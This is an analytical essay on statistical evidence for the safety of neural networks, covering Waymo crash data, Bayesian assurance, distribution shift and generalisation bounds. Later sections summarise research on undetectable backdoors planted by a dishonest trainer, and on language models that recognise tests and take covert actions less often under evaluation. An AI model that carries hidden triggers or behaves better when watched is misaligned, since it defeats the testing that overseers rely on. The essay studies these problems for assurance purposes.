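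Waymo, a robotaxi operator owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has now driven about that far. It reports over 270 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. But at least one crash during those miles was fatal. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona newspaper article based on federal crash reports.

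If this was the only death in the 270 million miles, the exact 95 per cent upper limit is 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, above the human rate. Excluding the death because the Waymo car did not cause it lowers the limit to 1.1, at the bottom of the human range. Human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over the same distance, too few for a convincing comparison. The national human rate also includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven much less or not at all.

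The evidence is much stronger for injuries, because they are common enough to count. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. Waymo's safety dashboard, which covers about 220 million miles up to March 2026, puts the reduction in these serious crashes at 47, or 94 per cent. This implies that human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo had 3. With three crashes observed, the exact 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's expected number is 7.8, so if the human benchmark is right, Waymo's true rate is probably below 16 per cent of the human one.

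Waymo's claims have had some outside scrutiny, as Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison for the first 56.7 million miles, divided into eleven types of crash. Waymo's summary of that study lists 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles showed a smaller advantage for minor collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent lower in that comparison, against 80 per cent for crashes with an injury.

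Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on how anyone classifies a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles of driving that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Against newer cars with modern driver assistance, a harder benchmark, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent.

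The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers over about 50 million miles. Robotaxi companies must report far more incidents than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers counted only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which were 22 per cent of the 736 reported. According to ConsumerAffairs, in *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4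 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

So there is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers do on the streets where the company operates. The mileage does not yet show that they kill fewer people, and it is far too low to confirm a rate 100 times below the human one. It also doesn't cover other conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, and in May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites. Waymo's mileage is not evidence about competitors' cars, and most competitors don't publish comparable mileage.

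Using the record in an assurance case raises two further difficulties. The software changed over those years, so under Littlewood's cautious rule only the miles since the last significant change would count. The crash rate also describes the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and conventional software, so it is not the failure rate of any network inside it. Even for the whole vehicle, 270 million miles at 30 miles an hour is only 9 million hours. If there had been no failure of any kind in that time, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate would be about one per 3 million hours, more than 300 times the airliner figure.

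### Starting from prior confidence

Aircraft software is nevertheless certified, and its record in service is good. Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with the prior confidence engineers gained from reviewing the design. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative version requires only one or two statements about the rate, and uses the least favourable set of beliefs that agrees with them.

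Let θ be the engineers' confidence that the system has no faults and so will never fail. With probability 1 − θ, it has some unknown failure rate *p* per demand. The system passes *n* tests, and the engineers want to know the probability that it will also handle the next 10*n* demands without failure.

Write *x* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ for the chance that a faulty system passes the *n* tests. Its chance of passing those and the next 10*n* demands is then *x*¹¹. A fault-free system passes everything, so

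P(10*n* more without failure) = (θ + (1 − θ)*x*¹¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)*x*)

Because *x* is unknown, the method uses the value that makes this probability lowest. That value lies between the extremes, because a faulty system with a high *p* would probably have failed the tests, and one with a very low *p* will probably survive the next 10*n* demands as well. Spreading the remaining belief over several failure rates cannot lower the probability further, because putting all of it on the single worst rate always lowers the probability at least as much.

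Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

11*x*¹⁰ + 10 × ((1 − θ)/θ) × *x*¹¹ = 1

and at that point the probability itself equals 11*x*¹⁰. For θ = 0.95, the solution is *x* ≈ 0.784, and the probability is 11 × 0.0876 ≈ 0.964. For θ = 0.5, *x* ≈ 0.747 and the probability is 11 × 0.05414 ≈ 0.596.

| Prior confidence θ in no faults | Lowest chance of 10*n* more demands without failure |
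|---|---|
| 50% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 96.4% |
| 99% | 99.3% |

When θ = 0.95, the worst failure rate is about one in 4*n* demands. A system with that rate has a 78 per cent chance of passing the tests but only a 9 per cent chance of surviving the next 10*n* demands.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to argue that engineers who are 95 per cent confident in their traditional assurance can expect ten times as much failure-free operation as they have tested. Testing alone would give only a 9 per cent chance of this, but almost all of the improvement comes from θ. A system with a 95 per cent chance of having no faults has at least a 95 per cent chance of never failing, before anyone has tested it. In the worst case, the *n* tests add only 1.4 percentage points, however large *n* is. The calculation turns confidence gained by understanding the design into a prediction about use.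 If the engineers have overestimated θ, a feasible number of tests may not reveal the error.

### A prior for a component that is known to fail

A pedestrian detector that made 10 errors in 10,000 tests clearly has faults, so its θ is zero and the argument doesn't apply to it. The same is true of most networks that interpret images. Some of their errors may be impossible to remove. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) divides a network's error rate into three parts. The estimation error is the difference in error rate between the trained network and the best network with the same structure. The approximation error is the difference between that best network and the best possible classifier. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which may make errors because, for instance, people label the same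 image differently. Developers can try to reduce the first two to zero, but not the third.

Zhao and colleagues therefore weaken the prior from "the failure probability is zero, with confidence θ" to "the failure probability is at most ε, with confidence θ". To illustrate where such a statement might come from, they imagine inputs along a line. For each of several examples, a formal proof shows that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance. If the network is right about the examples, and the right answer doesn't change within that distance either, the network can fail only on the parts of the line that no proof covers. If all inputs are equally likely, ε is the uncovered share of the line. The remaining doubt, 1 − θ, reflects the possibility that the proof tool has a bug or that a nearby input has a different right answer.

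They leave open how an engineer should assign a value to θ, which they regard as a problem for all safety cases. The size of ε is a separate difficulty. An image has many thousands of dimensions, so small regions around even millions of examples would probably leave almost all of the space uncovered.

The weaker prior also supports only much shorter predictions. Suppose ε is one in 10,000. The engineers can't rule out that the network fails at exactly this rate, which would give it a (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, chance of handling 10,000 inputs without an error. At ten images a second, 10,000 inputs arrive in 17 minutes. Being 99 per cent confident in that ε would not help, because the limit itself is too high for long operation. To make a prediction over years, the engineers would need a prior with an ε near the final target, and they would have to do most of the work of assurance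 before the calculation to justify it.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies such a case, a monitor in an automated car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. An assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor's failure probability is at most about 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and wants to be 95 per cent confident in some higher limit. If that limit is 10⁻⁹, the paper's formula requires about 840 million decisions without a failure, compared with 3 billion under the zero-failure rule. So even this strong prior reduces the required testing by less than a factor of four.

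They mainly ask what happens when the monitor fails once. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, and a log may record only that it failed. The missing detail makes an enormous difference, but only once a failure has occurred. In one example, the monitor fails after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed. With a weaker prior, the assessor who knows the kind of failure can never regain that confidence.

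Knowing less leads to more confidence here because the weaker prior sets a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each kind of failure. Under that prior, a good monitor could be one that never intervenes needlessly, in which case a single needless intervention proves that the monitor is not a good one. The assessor with the poorer log cannot draw this conclusion and ends up too optimistic. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result. Even with a better log, it can be hard to tell whether the monitor was right. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone must reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

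They also tested the assumption that decisions are independent. If an assessor doubts it even slightly, confidence rises at first as the failure-free run gets longer, but eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a very long run without failure becomes better evidence of a long stretch of easy conditions than of a reliable monitor. The limit in the example was only one failure in a hundred, so the effect is not confined to extremely low failure rates.

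### Building up confidence in service

Engineers can build up evidence for a billion hours in stages, because only a few systems are in use at first. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this method, called bootstrapping. If the systems will run for about 100,000 hours in the first year and prior confidence is high, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start under the tenfold rule. A year without failure then provides the evidence for the next year, when more systems are in use, and so on up to the lifetime of the fleet. Salako and Muhammad recommend introducing automated cars in similar stages.

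According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Philip Koopman, an American specialist in automated vehicle safety, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is well-founded confidence beforehand. He also points out that the first users bear a greater risk, because they rely on the system when engineers can justify only a relatively high limit on its failure rate. Later users benefit from the first users' experience. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but consider the practice ethical, because the risk is tolerable from the beginning and operation then only lowers the estimated risk. They compare it to the British principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable".

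This reply depends on prior confidence, which engineers don't have in a neural network. Without it, they have only the rule that *n* hours without failure give even odds of another *n*, and no reason to call the first year's risk tolerable. Pedestrians and other drivers also bear that risk, though they never chose to be early users.

In aviation, investigators look for the cause of each incident, and regulators can order a correction or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults this way greatly improves long-term safety, even if some repairs are imperfect. Repairing a neural network often means retraining it, and the developers then have to show how much of the network's earlier record applies to the new weights. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only to the period between significant software updates.

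Zhao and colleagues suggest restricting how the system operates while evidence is limited, and relaxing the restrictions as confidence grows. A robotaxi company might begin with a few mapped districts, low speeds and good weather. This keeps early risk low even without a strong prior. But each time the company lifts a restriction, the cars encounter inputs that were rare or absent in the miles already driven.

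## When the inputs in use differ from the inputs tested

Every confidence limit on an error rate assumes that test inputs and future inputs come from the same probability distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that this assumption underlies essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning. The test results alone cannot confirm it.

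### One per cent fog

Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 0.1 per cent of images wrong in clear weather and 5 per cent wrong in fog. Its developers test it on images of which 1 per cent show fog, so its error rate in testing is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%

The manufacturer then sells the car on a coast where 20 per cent of images show fog:

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%

The error rate on the coast is seven times higher, although the network hasn't changed. A test on 10,000 images would typically have shown 15 errors, giving an exact 95 per cent upper limit of 0.23 per cent, about a fifth of that rate. Testing more images of the same kind would widen the gap, because with a million of them the limit drops to about 0.16 per cent.

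Engineers can still say something if they know how far the two distributions differ. Write O(*x*) for the probability of input *x* in testing, O′(*x*) for its probability in use, and e(*x*) for 1 if the network gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. If no input is more than *r* times as common in use as in testing, then

Σ O′(*x*) e(*x*) ≤ *r* × Σ O(*x*) e(*x*)

Fog is 20 times as common on the coast, so the error rate there is at most 20 × 0.149 per cent, or about 3 per cent. This bound holds only if coastal fog looks like the fog in the test. If it is denser than any fog the developers photographed, some inputs in use had zero probability in testing, so *r* is infinite and there is no bound.

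### Rebuilding a test set

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing website Flickr at about the same time as the originals, and gave online workers nearly the same instructions for picking out images that showed a given category. Existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on 10,000 of these new images than on the original test set, and the best network fell from 83 to 72 per cent. On 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

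Chance accounts for only about one point of the lost accuracy in samples of this size. The newest networks generally lost the least, and the ranking barely changed. If repeated use of the old test sets had caused the loss, these networks should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the originals. To test this, they drew three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool, changing only how many workers had to agree that an image showed its category. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set when they matched its rate of agreement, 3.2 points lower when they required at least 70 per cent agreement for each image, and 2.1 points higher when they took the images with the most agreement. They had checked all three versions for wrong labels, and most people would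 probably have accepted any of them as a fair test, yet the results span 14 points. That is about as large as the accuracy gap between the best and worst of nearly all the modern networks they tried.

Safety claims depend on the error rate, and a small drop in accuracy can mean a large relative rise in that rate. The best CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent. The weakest method lost 12.5 points, but its error rate less than doubled. If this pattern continues at lower error rates, a small change in the inputs could multiply a very good network's error rate many times over.

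### Equal scores, different networks

Developers who train a network several times, as Nabney and colleagues advised, usually keep the version with the best score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this score can be a poor guide to how a network will perform on different inputs. They trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They then tested all 50 versions on ordinary ImageNet images and on copies of those images with strong artificial distortions.

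| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated ones, and a network's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on the distorted images. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data. An arbitrary choice such as the seed, rather than the data, then determines which of these networks the developers get. This is a reason to treat a retrained network as a new one, even if its test score exactly matches the old network's.

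They found the same problem in a medical system intended for real use, which detects diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in some of their random starting weights, then tested them on images from a type of camera that had supplied no training images. The ten scores varied more on these images than on the standard test set, and chance would produce such a difference less than one time in a hundred. Two of the networks gave equally reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. The Aston assessors had the same worry about using Questar with unfamiliar recorders.

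Sometimes the training data lead every network to the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Winkler and colleagues found that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. Held-out images from the same source contain the same marks, so a network that uses the ink scores well on them. The marks also reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph may not show, so even the most accurate possible classifier for those images would use them. More images of the same kind would not help. In use, the network is meant to assist diagnosis, when doctors have not yet marked the lesion.

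Larger networks trained on more data cope better with changed images. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a much larger network that had first been trained on about 300 million images. The copies averaged 56 per cent accuracy on pixelated images, compared with 20 per cent for ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, they averaged 52 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for ResNet-50. But the copies still differed from one another, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with changed contrast.

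These networks date from 2020 or earlier. The largest models of 2025 and 2026 have learned from far more varied data and may not lose as many points. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, still differ from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of models in real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two kinds apart. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one was 76 to 89 per cent. This would be about 50 per cent if both kinds came from the same distribution. The figures are approximate because the real conversations came from public sources, which probably don't match any company's actual traffic.

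### Weighting errors by how often they will occur

With separate error rates for clear weather and fog, engineers can work out the overall rate for any mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, turned this idea into a general method. They divide the space of possible inputs into many small cells. If Oᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell *i*, and λᵢ is the network's error rate inside that cell, the overall error rate is

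λ = Σᵢ Oᵢ λᵢ

The main advantage is that the two factors need different data. Engineers can estimate Oᵢ from unlabeled inputs, which a system in service can easily record. When the operational profile changes, they only have to update the weights Oᵢ.

Estimating λᵢ requires knowing the right answer for each test input. In the image collections that researchers have checked, images with different labels are always at least a certain distance apart. If the cells are smaller than that distance, every input in a cell should have the same right answer. One labelled example then gives the right answer for the whole cell, so a computer can generate as many more test inputs there as it needs. Zhao and colleagues count the network as always wrong in a cell whose examples have different labels. In a cell with no examples, they treat the network's most common answer as correct.

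They tried the method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, a maker of trains and railway signalling, in which each input is two numbers. A 250 by 250 grid divides the inputs into 62,500 cells. The error rate was 0.30 per cent when all cells counted equally and 0.49 per cent when they were weighted by the operational profile. The weighted rate was higher because most errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

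An ordinary held-out test of the same network gave 1.8 per cent, nearly four times as much. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness against small changes. But they also assume that their data represent the operational profile, in which case both figures estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. The rule for empty cells may explain part of the difference. If the network consistently gives the wrong answer in a cell without labels, the method counts that answer as right. Zhao and colleagues call this a strong assumption if the network has regions where it performs very badly.

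The reported upper limit of 0.4899 per cent does not match the variance in the table. The limit is the estimate, 0.4891 per cent, plus 1.96 standard deviations. The table's variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, which would put the limit at about 0.9 per cent. Either the table's figure is really a standard deviation or the limit is too low.

With more than a few dimensions, there are too many cells to check them all. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range in half would give about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each MNIST image into 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image into 16, and then checked only the most probable cells.

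| Data | Cells checked | Ordinary test error | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers per input | 62,500 (all) | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

At the speeds they report, this took about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10, and they could not give an upper limit for either. Leaving cells unchecked also restricts how low the limit can be, because the cautious assumption is that the network always fails in them. If the checked cells cover 99 per cent of inputs in use, the limit cannot then fall below 1 per cent, however well the network does in those cells.

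A coarser division by named conditions, such as fog, darkness or type of camera, is more practical, but rare conditions raise the same difficulty as rare groups of pedestrians. In the fog example, the 10,000 test images include only about 100 with fog. Five errors among them give an upper limit of about 10 per cent for fog, and hence about 2.2 per cent for the coast, twice the true rate. Conditions also combine. Ten conditions with four settings each produce about a million combinations, and some conditions will be missing from the list. (A separate monitor can flag some unfamiliar inputs while the system is running.)

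Testing by operational profile is well established for conventional software. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, described it as still at a very early stage for learned components and knew of only two other recent studies that explicitly used the profile in testing. They extended the cell method to robots, including simulated underwater vehicles.

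### Inputs that somebody chooses

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. A low error rate gives little protection against adversarial examples, because misclassified inputs can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every input.

For example, suppose each input consists of 10,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a network is wrong exactly when at least 5,155 of them are ones. This happens for about one input in a thousand. A typical input has about 5,000 ones, so an attacker can cause an error by changing 155 zeros to ones, less than 2 per cent of the bits. For 99 per cent of inputs, 271 changes are enough. Random changes would almost never cause an error, because the ones gained and lost nearly cancel out. If the network is wrong only when at least 5,300 bits are ones, errors become about a million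 times rarer, at about one in a billion inputs, but the attacker still needs only about 300 changes for a typical input, less than twice as many as before.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier proofs that a random input made up of *d* numbers is very likely to lie within a distance of order √*d* from a point where the classifier's answer changes. The result holds for any classifier that doesn't give nearly every input the same answer. Real images are not random numbers, but researchers have found adversarial examples for many kinds of classifier.

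The probability of failure per demand is irrelevant when an attacker can choose the inputs. Engineers instead have to ask whether the attacker could cause an error by altering a given input. Sampling may find such an error but cannot rule one out. A proof of local robustness can rule out errors within a set distance of an input, but each proof covers only one input.

### Hidden triggers

The attacker may also be the person who trained the network. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The bank checks the network on its own held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it very slightly. The company could sell this service to applicants.

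"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, both under cryptographic assumptions. The first covers every kind of classifier and assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A dishonest trainer can then add a backdoor such that nobody without the key can find a single input, in any feasible amount of computing time, on which the altered network and the original give different answers. No feasible test of the network's behaviour will therefore reveal the backdoor, and the altered network's measured error rate will be essentially the same as the original's. Someone who inspects the network's code might still notice that it contains something extra.

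The second result removes that hope, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. If some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, even an inspector with all the weights and the training data cannot feasibly tell a network with a backdoor from one without. The trainer can plant the backdoor while using the prescribed data and training program, by tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to networks trained in the usual way, with all the weights adjusted.

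The first result is compatible with the confidence limits. An error rate of 0.1 per cent on random loan applications may be correct, since altered applications almost never occur by chance. The second also limits structural assurance, because even a complete inspection of these networks' weights is not enough. A buyer can instead demand evidence of how the company trained the network, including where its random numbers came from. A buyer can also add random noise to each input and average the network's answers. This cancels small alterations, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need larger alterations.

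### Models that recognise a test

Language models can also behave differently in tests even if nobody has planted a trigger. If a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, those signs are a condition like fog, except that they are very common in testing and rare in use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be a tenth of the rate in use.

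In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published evidence that this happens to some extent. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. The researchers trained the models o3 and o4-mini to read and apply rules against such behaviour. Across more than 180 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

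Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and after the training this reasoning mentioned being tested more often, so the researchers edited it. Covert actions became more frequent when they removed mentions of testing and rarer when they added them. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore occur only in tests. On a separate set of conversations chosen to resemble real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, though OpenAI warns that the two measurements used different methods and are not directly comparable. OpenAI also reports no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming.

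Li and colleagues found that the newest model they tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI was better at recognising tests than that company's older models. But they asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently.

The evidence is mixed on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, who manipulated this awareness inside several models. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who edited the written reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers.

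Counting how often models mention a test doesn't settle how often they recognise one. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), such mentions stayed below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few, but says models probably sometimes recognise a test without writing so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal values.

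An outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which cites a 2026 document by Anthropic.

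## Bounds derived from training data and network size

An error limit based on held-out examples does not use the network's size or its training score, but another argument uses both. A network can get a perfect training score by memorising the labels only if it has enough weights. Nine weights are too few to memorise the labels of 10,000 examples, so if a nine-weight network gets them all right, it has probably found a pattern that also holds for new examples.

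A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the gap between a network's error rate on its training data and its error rate on new data from the same distribution. European aviation guidance calls for developers to provide such bounds, so their tightness matters in practice.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose the nine-weight engine network only has to decide whether to raise a warning, and each weight has 8 bits, which allows 256 values. Training then picks one of 256⁹ = 2⁷² candidate networks, or about 5 × 10²¹. A candidate is bad if its true error rate is above ε. The chance that a given bad candidate gets all *m* independent examples right is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).

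The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Mathematicians call this the union bound. If |H| is the number of candidates, then

P(some bad candidate gets all *m* examples right) ≤ |H| × e^(−ε*m*)

Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for *m* gives

*m* = (ln|H| + ln(1/α)) / ε

Here ln|H| is about 50. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 5 per cent, the engineers need (50 + 3)/0.05, or about 1,060 training examples, all classified correctly. The limit then holds for whichever candidate network training selected. A held-out test supports the same limit with 60 error-free examples, because the network is already fixed and only the ln(1/α) term remains. The training-set bound needs about 1,000 more because the same examples were used to select the network.

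If the network makes some training errors, a formula like Hoeffding's applies instead:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln|H| + ln(1/α)) / 2*m*)

With *W* weights of 32 bits each, ln|H| is about 22*W*, so the first formula requires roughly 22*W*/ε examples. Apart from the constant, this is the rule of thumb that Fischer repeated in the 1990s.

### Counting labellings instead

If weights can take any real value, there are infinitely many candidate networks, and summing over them gives no useful bound. But many settings of the weights give identical labels on any given set of examples. The standard proof uses a hypothetical second sample as large as the training set. A network that fits the first sample but has a high true error rate will probably do badly on the second, so it is enough to count the different ways the candidates can label the two samples together.

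The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Take straight lines that separate points on a sheet of paper into two groups. Three points in a triangle have eight possible labellings, and some line produces each of them. If four points form a square, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. No other arrangement of four points works either, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3.

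When the number of points *m* exceeds the VC dimension *d*, a class can label them in at most (e*m*/*d*)ᵈ ways, which grows much more slowly than the 2ᵐ conceivable labellings. For straight lines in the plane (*d* = 3) and 100 points, the bound is about 740,000, compared with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conceivable labellings. The logarithm of this bound then replaces ln|H|, and the argument for finite classes works again.

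Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied this to neural networks. Their networks consist of threshold units, which output +1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. A network with *N* such units and *W* weights, counting the thresholds, has a VC dimension of at most 2*W* log₂(e*N*). They deduced that if the training set has at least

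*m* = (32*W*/ε) × ln(32*N*/ε)

random examples, and the network gets all but a fraction ε/2 of them right, then its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most ε. The chance that this is wrong is at most 8e^(−1.5*W*), which is negligible for any network of useful size.

They also proved a converse for networks with one hidden layer. If the number of examples is below a fixed multiple of *W*/ε, then for any training method there are distributions on which some setting of the weights would classify every input correctly, but the method has at least a 1 per cent chance of choosing weights with an error rate above ε.

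One example is a network with 42 inputs, one hidden layer of 300 units and about 13,000 weights, for which the target error rate is 1 per cent.

| Basis | Examples |
|---|---|
| Held-out test without errors, 95% confidence | 300 |
| Converse: with fewer, training can fail on some distributions | 39,000 |
| Rule of thumb, *W*/ε | 1.3 million |
| Theorem without its constants | 14 million |
| Theorem as proved | 580 million |

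Baum and Haussler called the constant 32 "undoubtably an overestimate" and made no serious attempt to reduce it. They expected the number of examples actually needed to be close to the rule of thumb, which they credited to Widrow, whose experience suggested it worked fairly well. But even without the constants, a small network needs about ten million labelled examples to support a limit on the error rate that a held-out test supports with 300. By the rule of thumb, a limit of one error in a million would take over ten billion examples.

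The theorem also does not cover the units used in most current networks, including the max units in the engine example. Later work extended the approach to these units, but the resulting bounds are worse.

### Networks that can fit anything

Modern networks fall far short of the required number of examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 600 hidden units on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. It had 471,000 weights, and the best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million. The resulting bound on the error rate is vacuous, meaning that it is no lower than 100 per cent or no lower than the error rate from guessing. On MNIST, such bounds are already vacuous with 72 units in the first hidden layer, because those units have more weights than there are training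 images. Yet the network with 600 units got only 1.8 per cent of the test images wrong.

A tighter theorem of the same kind could not close this gap. Dziugaite and Roy say their work responded to experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), who trained networks with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The networks reached almost zero training error and still did well on new images. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, the same kind of network again reached almost zero training error after only slightly longer training.

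Dziugaite and Roy repeated this on a small scale. Their network with 600 hidden units got 0.7 per cent of its training examples wrong when trained on random labels, compared with 0.1 per cent when trained on true labels. The network trained on random labels got 50.8 per cent of test images wrong, as expected when each image is randomly assigned one of two labels.

A theorem that uses only the number of examples, the network structure and the training error, and holds for every distribution, must give both networks nearly the same limit, because these quantities are nearly the same for both. Any limit much below 50 per cent would be false for the network with random labels, so the theorem cannot give a useful limit for the good network either. For a network this flexible, a low training error and a count of the weights are therefore not enough evidence of a low error rate.

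The theorems so far all rely on uniform convergence, which means they show that training error and true error are close for every network in the class at once. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that a flexible network always has some weights that fit both the training data and the test data, and others that fit only the training data. They cite Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) for the conclusion that uniform convergence is impossible over the whole class of such networks. A useful bound must distinguish the network that training finds from the bad ones it could have found.

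### Small weights

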